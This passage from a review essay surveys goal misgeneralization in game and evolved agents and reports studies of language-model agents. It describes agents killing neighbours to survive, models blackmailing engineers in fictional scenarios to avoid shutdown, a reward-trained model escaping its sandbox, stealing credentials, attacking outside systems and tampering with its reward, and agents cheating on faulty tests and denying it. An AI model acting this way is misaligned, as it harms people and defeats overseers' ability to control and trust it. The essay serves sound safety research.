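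| Tree harvester | As many trees as possible, quickly | More reward | The agent could clear the grid |
| Follower | Its partner's route | The right order of spheres | The partner took a wrong order |

These tendencies fit the definition of a drive and were part of the trained policy. Like the step-counting Avida program, the CoinRun agent relied on an accident of level design, but it pursued its proxy more flexibly, getting past unfamiliar obstacles on the way. Shah and colleagues note that they built many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

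### How many varied levels are enough

The obvious remedy is to train agents on some levels where the proxy fails. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, their agents became much more likely to collect it in the test. Shah and colleagues scattered the coin over only the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins placed anywhere. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

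*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels, and each level is worth at most one point. A policy that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy. More generally, the researchers prove that when the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, at least one policy that training would accept pursues the proxy goal perfectly. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

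In their experiments, they varied the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In a maze with cheese in the corner and in a new version of keys and chests, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10 per cent. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't hold for every game.

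The alternative they recommend is to choose levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible average score on a level and the agent's own:

regret = V(best policy) − V(agent).

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret on levels where the cheese is there, but high regret on levels where it is elsewhere. A program that selects levels for high regret will keep presenting levels with the cheese outside the corner until the agent learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to minimizing its maximum regret can't fail badly on any mixture of the available levels.

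In practice, the program has to find and recognize the rare levels. One method stored and replayed high-regret levels, and another also made small edits to them. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, all versions of both methods produced agents that went to the cheese. The best version combined editing with an exact calculation of the highest possible score, and worked at every share of such levels above zero that the researchers tried. Calculating that score required a program that could solve each level, which would be hard to write for a more complex world.

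Without the exact calculation, the program estimated the best possible score on a level from the highest score the agent had achieved there. In the keys and chests game, the editing method then did worse than choosing levels at random. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were unreliable and the program failed to pick out the levels that mattered.

Replaying levels also can't help if none of them separates the two goals. Editing solved this problem only when the edits could produce such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. So someone has to build a world that can vary in the right ways, and the reward has to be correct in the unusual levels too. Shah and colleagues think it is a core difficulty to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variation, because many features of the world stay constant throughout training without anyone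 noticing.

### Opponents as a source of variety

Researchers who use open-ended training hope to avoid this difficulty by letting the agents create some of the variety themselves. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. The number of players, boxes and walls varied from game to game, and hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move.

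The agents earned nothing for touching objects, but as each team improved, objects became useful to the other. After about 25 million games, hiders began building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and 10 million games later hiders were dragging the ramps away and locking them in place. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The physics let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before seekers could use them. When the researchers randomized the worlds less, fewer of these stages appeared.

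Baker and colleagues tested how well their hide-and-seek agents could learn something new by giving them further training on tasks that required navigation, construction or remembering hidden objects. On several tasks, these agents learned faster or finished with higher scores than untrained agents or agents previously trained on rewards for exploration, though the differences were "not drastic".

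Even a large difference would have revealed little about goals, because each task had its own reward and the agents' networks changed as they trained on it. A test of goals would keep the network fixed and remove the reason for a habit. For example, hiders in a world without seekers might keep locking ramps, which would resemble collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Or they might stop at once, if the habit depended on seeing an opponent.

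### XLand and goals that change from task to task

DeepMind's XLand varied the goal as well as the world. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated each task from a landscape with movable objects, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals combined simple conditions such as being near, holding or seeing something. For example, an agent could meet one goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent. The agent received its goal as an input and earned a point for every step in which it met that goal.

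Most randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before using a task, the system ran the agent and a policy that acted at random on it ten times each. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored very high, the agent usually beat the random policy, and the random policy scored poorly. The thresholds for these conditions determined which tasks each agent practised through reinforcement learning, and they evolved during training. Whenever one agent in the population clearly outperformed another across the range of tasks, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changed the copy's thresholds.

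The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the held-out test tasks, and the remaining tasks were impossible for people too. An agent needed only one rewarded step out of 900 to count as succeeding, so Stooke and colleagues also compared the final agent's scores with the best that a set of reference agents could achieve. Both measures are based on the reward the agent earned, so they don't show what it was pursuing.

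Another of their tests gave better evidence of the agent's goal. In 500 tasks, they replaced the goal partway through the game, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well on the new goal as it did when the researchers also cleared its memory when the goal changed. An agent that kept pursuing the first goal, or that sought the same kind of object whatever its instructions, would have done much worse. Varied goals also make some proxies useless. The maze agent could succeed in training by going to whatever was yellow, but an XLand agent that went to any purple object would often choose the wrong one, because purple objects came in four shapes.

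Varying some features of the training worlds does not prepare an agent for changes in features that stayed fixed. The training worlds had no inescapable pits. When the researchers put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there. This looks like a capability failure, since the agent was apparently heading for the right object but had not learned to build a ramp across.

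Stooke and colleagues also tested XLand agents in a game where an agent could move either of two equally distant spheres to its floor, while another player wanted one of them elsewhere. As training went on, agents more often chose the sphere that the other player did not want. On average, this did not clearly raise their own reward in this game, so their scores would not have revealed the change. The researchers attribute it to the shifting mix of training tasks. Avoiding conflict may have been useful in other games and become a habit, but the researchers did not test whether agents still avoided the contested sphere when the other player stood still.

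*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes a second version of XLand, which added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere touched a black cube, both might disappear and a new object appear. The system could hide some or all of a rule, so the agent had to experiment. The agent played each task several times in a row and kept its memory between attempts, but its network's weights did not change during testing. Training drew on 25 billion tasks and favoured those with high estimated regret. It used a version of the replay method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested against goal misgeneralization.

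The agent improved with repeated attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks produced better test scores than training on a pool of 200 million. But the agent received its goal as an input, so it mainly had to discover how the world worked. It failed at a task that required using one object to move another, a situation extremely rare in training.

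Some newer experiments hide the goal as well. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid, a faster version of XLand on a flat grid. The agent is never told the goal or the rules, and it is rewarded only at the end of a successful attempt. It has to infer the goal from the objects it sees and the effects of its actions, so it could again learn a proxy instead. For example, if a certain object had appeared mainly in tasks with a certain goal, an agent might pursue that goal whenever it saw the object. The simulator can compute the exact sequence of subgoals for every task, so researchers could build test tasks that pair the object with a different goal and check which sequence the agent follows.

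### Tests that look beyond the score

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should study trained agents as biologists study animals. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 cells with lakes, predators and cows that the agent can eat. The agent sees only the cells around it, and each game has a new layout. Its reward at each step is

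R = 0.1 × [1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy)],

where s is +1 if a store is above 5, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent with all four stores above 5 receives 0.5. The researchers describe the reward as positive only in that case, but by their formula an agent with two stores above 5 and two below still receives 0.1.

The reward doesn't depend directly on predators or places, but agents explored each new arena and then returned to food patches they had found earlier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the history of each patch to learn what influenced these choices. Agents favoured patches that they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows. Nearness to water had no detectable effect. Like Kanagawa and Doya's prey, the agents came to avoid danger as part of surviving, without being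 rewarded for it directly.

Some of these habits did not show up in the reward curves. Agents that could see only ahead ended training with similar rewards to agents that could see all round, but they explored further early in training and often searched small areas more densely. The researchers could also read an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future from its memory, but only if the agent had also been trained to report its position. Without that extra training, the readings were no better than chance, so the survival reward alone had not produced this internal map.

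The statistical model describes what the agents' choices correlated with, which is more informative than a score but doesn't identify a goal. The test arenas had new layouts but followed the same rules as the training arenas. Cows always appeared at fixed places, so returning to a remembered patch usually led to food. An arena where cows moved after each visit would show whether agents sought the food or the familiar place.

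When a policy is simple enough, researchers can also read it directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions. In training, the target was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent's rule solved this layout without following the target, before anyone moved the target to check. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, though an agent that has seen only one layout may have learned a route rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization because agents trained without it tend to memorize actions that fail elsewhere.

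Langosco and colleagues also checked whether their test, which examines an agent's path, can distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one that is lost. On artificial paths through a small grid, the test gave a probability of more than 0.999 that a path to the target's old position was goal-seeking, and only 0.07 for the path of a policy that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

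Testing many agents in many worlds is more practical. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents from more than 100 different training procedures, each in more than 250 environments unlike those it trained in. It aims to predict from an agent's training how the agent will behave in new environments, including when it has trained on several goals in sequence. This is closer to the systematic work that Shah and colleagues called for, because it examines which goals agents acquire across a range of training histories, including ones not chosen to produce a striking failure.

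## Language-model agents: survival behaviour and learned cheating

Langosco and colleagues' game agents started as networks with random weights, so their pursuit of corners and keys must have come from the levels they trained on. But before a language model enters a simulation, its developers have already trained it to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and then to be helpful and complete tasks. To use it as an agent, researchers describe a situation in words, ask for the next action, carry it out and repeat. If such an agent tries to survive, the simulation may have had no part in creating that tendency.

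### Foraging without a stated goal

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded. They put the models into a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for food. The world was a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used 2 units of energy to move one step, 1 to stay still or send a message, and 150 to reproduce. They gained 50 by moving onto a food cell and died if their energy fell below zero. They could also give energy to nearby agents, or kill them and take their energy.

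The instructions listed these rules but set no goal. At each step, an agent received a description of its surroundings and status, any messages, and its own notes from the last three steps. It then had to describe its "thoughts and feelings" and choose an action.

Every model foraged when alone, but the same model could appear to forage well or poorly depending on how its surroundings were described. Agents collected two to three times as much energy when given a list of coordinates as when given a map drawn in text characters.

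Masumori and Ikegami tested reproduction separately, using only GPT-4o-mini because growing populations were expensive to run. With plenty of food, the population grew exponentially, and most agents reproduced soon after they became able to. The researchers suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. However, reproducing was one of only six available actions, and the status report listed each agent's descendants. An agent choosing actions at random would reproduce, on average, within about six steps of becoming able to. Comparing the GPT-4o-mini agents with random ones would show how much of the pattern can be explained without a drive.

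### Two agents and no food

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each in a world without food. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at most double that. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack: default / "game" | Trials with sharing: default / "game" |
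|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% / 17% | 0% / 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% / 0% | 17% / 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% / 0% | 83% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have "genuine survival instincts". They read GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" version as a sign that it had taken the default version seriously. But the drop would fit equally well if the model were continuing whatever kind of story the instructions suggest.

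The study also seems to have run only six trials per condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the reported spreads fit that number. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The results don't support the researchers' statement that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

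### Treasure beyond the poison

In another test, following an instruction threatened the agent's survival. The researchers told single agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps, and warned them that the way led through a poison area where an agent that stepped on the poison would "die soon". In a control version, a safe path led to the same treasure.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied on the safe path but complied in only 33 per cent of trials with poison. GPT-4o-mini also complied in 33 per cent of trials with poison, but it complied in only 50 per cent on the safe path, so some of its failures were probably due to incompetence. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83 per cent of trials with poison, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all of them.

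The three models that always complied may have died before reaching the treasure, since they moved an average of 6.7 cells north in the poisoned world, compared with 12.7 to 14 in the safe one. If so, an agent that turned back gave up a task it could not have finished, which is weak evidence that it valued its life above the task.

The models that acted to preserve themselves also differed between the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials without food, yet walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away its last energy but mostly refused to cross the poison. Perhaps an explicit instruction overrides a survival drive in some models and not in others, but these results don't show a drive that persists across situations.

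### Births and deaths without selection

Agents in this world were born and died, but they did not evolve, because every agent in a population ran on the same model with the same general instructions, as did its children. Agents could not inherit caution from their parents, so the death of reckless agents could not make the next generation more careful. *TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to evolution. An agent that spends enough energy creates a new agent with a slightly altered copy of its personality traits. Selection could then favour some traits over others, though the underlying model would stay the same.

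Masumori and Ikegami think the survival behaviour comes from human writing. Evolution shaped how people reason about danger, food and rivals, people wrote that reasoning down, and the models learned to predict it. On this account, the selection that produced the behaviour acted on human ancestors.

This possibility makes language models poor subjects for studying whether an environment creates drives. When an Avida population descended from a random walker comes to avoid predators, a population without predators provides a control. A language model's training text already includes countless accounts of people escaping danger, along with accounts of generosity and self-sacrifice. That text could explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts as easily as GPT-4o's attacks, so the explanation needs a separate test.

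### Text, later training or the prompt

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests the influence of text by comparing models whose initial training included different material about AI. The baseline model gave misaligned answers to 45 per cent of one set of questions. Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems, at about 1 per cent of the training text, raised this to 51 per cent, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9 per cent. Training text can therefore change how a model acts when it answers as an AI. The experiment didn't vary the text about hungry animals or shipwrecked sailors, which might matter more when a model acts on a grid with food.

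*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic similarly said it believed the original source of this behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It added that the later stages of its training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

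Later training can also affect survival behaviour. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models with more training on human feedback more often gave answers that favoured avoiding shutdown. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models on single answers that argued for the model's continued operation, then tested them in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, with conversations of up to eight turns. The models trained on rewritten versions of ordinary answers argued most strongly for their own preservation, so the training on single answers carried over to longer conversations.

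A set of comparisons could separate these sources.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Models whose initial training did or didn't include stories of people, animals and AI systems struggling to survive | Human text contributes |
| One model before and after its later training | Later training contributes |
| "You stop acting" instead of "you die", with the same energy rules | The wording contributes |
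| The model acts for itself, or advises another agent in the same position | The model favours itself |
| Children inherit altered instructions, and parents reproduce according to energy or at random | Selection contributes |

None of these is easy. So much human writing involves survival that nobody could remove it all, and a model without later training may follow instructions too poorly to play. Masumori and Ikegami did check the phrase "attack and kill", though not the word "die". In preliminary trials, agents behaved much the same when the instructions said "attack" or "attack and eliminate" instead.

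Researchers have already tried a similar comparison between self and other. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software, once in the role of the old software and once in the role of the new. If the model treats the cost of switching as important only when it would be replaced, it is favouring its own role.

### Survival games with newer models

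No direct repeat of the Sugarscape study with 2026 models seems to exist, but Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, ran a related experiment with five small models, most of them recent. Their agents earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it by generating text. A call to a model cost

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it generated and S is its size in billions of parameters. Generating 10,000 tokens cost a model of size 4 about 300 units and one of size 9 about 450, while a correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800. An agent with no energy left shut down until another agent gave it some.

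The instructions made survival every agent's primary motivation, so the experiment can't show whether a survival drive appears unprompted. But changing one sentence of the instructions, the stated goal, changed how often most models donated energy. When the goal was to maximize their own energy, agents never donated. When it was to maximize the group's total, one model spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, three spent between 3 and 13 per cent, and one still never donated. Most donations went to the two larger models, which kept running out of energy. Two of the smaller models, which had never shut down in the competitive version, now did so in some runs, partly because they had given so much away.

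Hansen and colleagues also let agents cheaply sabotage a job so that nobody could earn from it. Only one model did this, four times, all in the competitive version. Sabotage took income from rivals without killing them, so we can't infer from its rarity whether newer models would attack as GPT-4o did.

Larger differences appeared in five 15-day simulated societies that the start-up Emergence AI ran in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the society run by Claude had no crime, while the one run by Grok had 183 crimes and died out within four days. Because there was only one society per model, we can't tell how much of this was chance.

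### Training that rewarded cheating

The effects of later training are easier to establish when researchers can compare the same model before and after it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model extensively with reinforcement learning in 80 environments that Anthropic uses for real training. They knew that a model could earn the reward in all of them by cheating. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat.

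The cheating spread to situations far from those environments. In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted computer, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system after describing that system as real, although the researchers had told it that its internet connection was real and that outside targets were off limits. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

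Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Rewarding cheating had apparently produced a drive towards high scores without a drive to survive. Like the Avida programs that stopped copying themselves in a test, the model behaved differently depending on how it would be judged.

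Hacker-Opus learned to exploit a faulty reward, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward was correct throughout training. The behaviour later transferred, as Hacker-Opus went on seeking high scores by means that its training environments had never offered. OpenAI calls such a model a reward-seeker if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. This definition applies whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

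Some of the evidence for what Hacker-Opus was pursuing comes from its written reasoning, in which it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Such evidence may become harder to get, because several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes all such results harder to interpret. According to figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this suspicion appeared to affect Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the model.

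The comparison with the earlier version does not establish whether cheating caused the attacks, because Hacker-Opus had not only practised cheating but also had much more reinforcement learning. Testing a model with the same amount of training in environments without exploits would show which of the two was the cause. Qi and colleagues call cheating only a plausible cause of similar incidents in the real world.

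To reduce the problem, they recommend searching training environments for exploits, monitoring what models do during training, and using inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that a particular cheat is acceptable, so that it is less likely to learn that breaking rules is acceptable in general. They expect cheating to become harder to eliminate as models improve, and present inoculation as a way to limit the damage from any that remains.

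### Cheating learned from a teammate

Models also cheat without being deliberately trained to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether such models become more likely to cheat after seeing another agent do it.

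Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each one beforehand. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Of these, 16,129 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

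Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33 per cent of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated.

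The record seems to have influenced agents in two ways, by suggesting that cheating was permitted and by showing them how to do it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code shown was the same. Most agents still copied the method despite the reported penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

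Not every model showed this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models copy cheats more often may depend on the task.

Cheating also spread without acceptance labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after those three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30.

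These networks met more of the conditions for evolution than the Sugarscape world did, even though no agents were born or died in them. A way of cheating passed from agent to agent, each agent wrote its own version, and in the team experiments the accepted versions spread more than the rejected ones. The models themselves never changed, so if anything evolved, it was the method in the shared record.

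Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The habit carried over to a new task mainly when the agent could still see the conversation where it had picked it up. Hacker-Opus's habit was in its trained weights, so starting a new conversation would not remove it.

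## How often drives evolved and how they failed elsewhere

Vaid tested more than 20,000 agents, so he could give precise figures for cheating. In digital evolution the comparable unit is the run, and the evidence for some drives comes from five runs or fewer. The table gives an exact 95 per cent interval for each count, which is the range of true rates consistent with that count.

| Drive | Where it sat | Runs that produced it (interval) | What arose instead | Transfer test |
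|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back after 127 steps | Policy | 1 of 50 (0.1–11%) | Other strategies, such as stopping one step past the trail's end | Turned back too early on a lengthened trail, didn't reproduce on two new ones |
| New way of moving among predators (Avida) | Policy | 27 of 30 (73–98%) | Movement like the ancestors' | Usually beat other prey in a world without predators |
| Fear of predators | Inherited reward | 3 of 5 (15–95%) | Attraction to predators | None |
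| Attraction to pitfalls | Inherited reward | 5 of 5 reported (48–100%) | Two more populations died out | None |
| Foraging inland with a compass, 512-cell beach | Policy | 4 of 4 (40–100%) | Nothing else with a compass, extinction without one | None |
| Gathering with other foragers | Policy | One network tested, no count | Stronger or weaker versions | Still gathered where there was no food |
| Preferring steady flowers | Learning bias | 5 of 10 (19–81%) | Bees that didn't choose by reward | Kept the preference when both colours gave the same average |
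| Choosing safe options after evolving without tasks that rewarded risk | Learning bias | Averages over 100 simulations | Lower learning rates for bad surprises, where tasks were mixed | Chose worse, safe options more often than agents that had met both kinds of task |
| Lighting up at food, among clones | Policy | 20 of 20 (83–100%) | Nine of the 20 also used a second colour elsewhere | Foraging fell by 44% (one colour) or 16% (two) among strangers |
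| Approaching stuck partners, among clones | Policy | Averages over ten runs | Avoiding them, where partners were unrelated | None |

Researchers tested transfer for six of these ten drives, but not for either of the two encoded in an inherited reward. That gap is unfortunate because agents with an inherited reward could provide the clearest evolved examples of goal misgeneralization.

### What a small count can show

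If a drive evolves in a share p of runs, the chance that it evolves in all four runs is p⁴, which is 2.5 per cent when p is 0.40. Four out of four is therefore compatible with a drive that appears in only 40 per cent of such runs. For a mixed result, the lower limit is the rate at which that count or a higher one has a 2.5 per cent chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which that count or a lower one does. Three of five gives a range of 15 to 95 per cent, so the results from Kanagawa and Doya's default world don't show whether fear is usual or unusual.

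Even five matching runs could be luck. If the reward for seeing pitfalls had no effect on survival and was equally likely to drift up or down, all five runs would end on the same side of zero in one out of 16 experiments.

Small counts are better suited to detecting large differences. On the 512-cell beach of Bejjani and colleagues, inland foraging evolved in all four runs with a compass and in none of the four without one. The intervals for the two rates overlap, at 40 to 100 per cent and 0 to 60 per cent. But if the compass made no difference, a split this extreme would occur only about 3 per cent of the time.

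The researchers also ran agents without a compass in a 256-cell world, with four runs at each of seven starting population sizes. Inland foraging evolved in one of the 28 runs. If we pool the sizes, the interval for how often it evolves is 0.1 to 18 per cent, which is narrower than the interval from the earlier runs.

These intervals reflect only chance differences between runs of the same experiment. Changing the settings, such as by making the beach smaller, can affect the results more.

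### Missing runs and published surprises

The interval for pitfalls leaves out the two populations that died out. If neither had evolved the attraction, the count would be five of seven, and the interval would run from 29 to 96 per cent. Excluding runs has a larger effect in the richest food setting of the predator study, where Kanagawa and Doya kept five of 13 runs. Even if all five had agreed, the eight excluded runs could have reversed the majority.

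Excluding extinct populations overstates how often a drive evolves if populations without it tend to die out, and understates it if the drive itself kills the populations that have it. Both can happen in the same kind of world. On the smallest beach, two of four populations with a compass foraged inland, but one of these later died out. The other was the only one of the four to survive, so counting only survivors would give one out of one instead of two out of four.

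The 192 additional runs by Bejjani and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale. Inland foraging evolved in 68 of them, but 135 populations died out and only 57 survived, so at least 11 of the populations that foraged inland must have died out. A paper can avoid the ambiguity by reporting how often a behavior evolved both as a share of all runs and as a share of survivors.

Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose 100 laboratories each evolve ten populations, and an odd behaviour appears in 2 per cent of all populations. About 18 laboratories will see it at least once. If only those laboratories publish, every published rate will be at least 10 per cent. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers tend to share such stories only with each other, which makes it hard for others to correct for the unpublished populations.

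Grabowski and colleagues reported all 50 of their populations, so their count doesn't have this problem. But they chose to study step-counting after seeing it, and they might have studied a different strange trick if another population had evolved one. Another 50 populations would therefore be more likely to produce something surprising than to produce a step-counter.

### Restarting evolution from saved ancestors

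Counting how often an outcome evolves in runs from a common starting point gives its odds at the start, but doesn't show when it became likely. *Contingency and Determinism in Evolution* (Blount, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of replay experiment. Ordinary repeated runs are parallel replays, in which identical populations evolve under the same conditions. An analytic replay can show when an outcome became likely, because it restarts evolution from several points in one population's past and compares how often the outcome evolves again from each.

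In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (2023), Ferguson and Ofria used analytic replays to study learning in Avida. They simplified the trail task of Pontes and colleagues. At each point on the trail, programs had to execute the instruction for forward, left, right or back, instead of moving around a grid. Each correct move raised fitness by 25 per cent. As in the original task, the cues for left and right were random, but the first turn always went the same way.

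Learning evolved in 16 of 200 populations, or 8 per cent (interval 4.6 to 12.7). In 140 populations, the organisms relied on correcting their errors, 15 populations had learning that worked only some of the time, and 24 handled too few moves to be classified. The remaining five used mixed or less reliable strategies. Two of the 15 populations with partial learning had ancestors that learned fully, but a count at the end of the run does not show this.

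The researchers then traced four successful lineages back to the start, numbering each ancestor whose code differed from its parent's. They started 50 new populations from every 50th ancestor and recorded the share that evolved learning. They repeated this for every ancestor in the intervals where that share rose most.

| Lineage | Largest rise in the chance of learning from one step | Effect on fitness at the time | Further steps until learning appeared |
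|---|---|---|---|
| A | To 92% | None | 53 |
| B | From 44% to 80% | Increased it | 91 |
| C | By 64 percentage points | Reduced it | 26 |
| D | By 50 percentage points | None | 8 |

In lineage C, the program originally told left from right by checking which cue was the smaller number, but this worked in only half of lifetimes. The decisive mutation replaced this check with a test of whether two numbers were equal. At first the change destroyed what learning the program had, but six steps later another mutation combined with it and raised fitness well above its earlier level.

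The chance of evolving learning can also fall. In lineage A, it passed 50 per cent at step 432 and then dropped to 20 per cent by step 480. Ferguson and Ofria found that mutations between those steps had dismantled code for storing the left cue. The code was not in use at the time, but a later learner could have used it.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Each replay began with a single program, and Ferguson and Ofria excluded populations that died before reproducing. At the worst-affected step, they counted only 38 of 50 replays. If learning had evolved in 19 of those, they would have reported 50 per cent, although the rate across all 50 replays was 38 per cent. Even with all 50 replays counted, a true rate of 50 per cent can easily produce an estimate of 36 or 64 per cent. Because the estimates are this noisy, chance tends to exaggerate the largest jump in a long series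 of them.

Starting from the ancestors of the eventual winner adds another bias. Escondo and Ferguson measured it in *Summarizing Populations*, using a simpler system in which populations of 1,000 strings of 20 bits evolved towards the best possible string. They restarted evolution from complete copies of past populations, then from populations made up only of copies of one ancestor of the winner. The second method consistently gave higher odds. A promising mutant had 999 competitors in the original population and might have left no descendants, but the replay began with a whole population of its copies. They conclude that the 2023 study probably overestimated the odds for this reason. The rises in that study's replays may still be real, but they may have been smaller or come later in the actual populations.

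### Near misses and outcomes that only looked impossible

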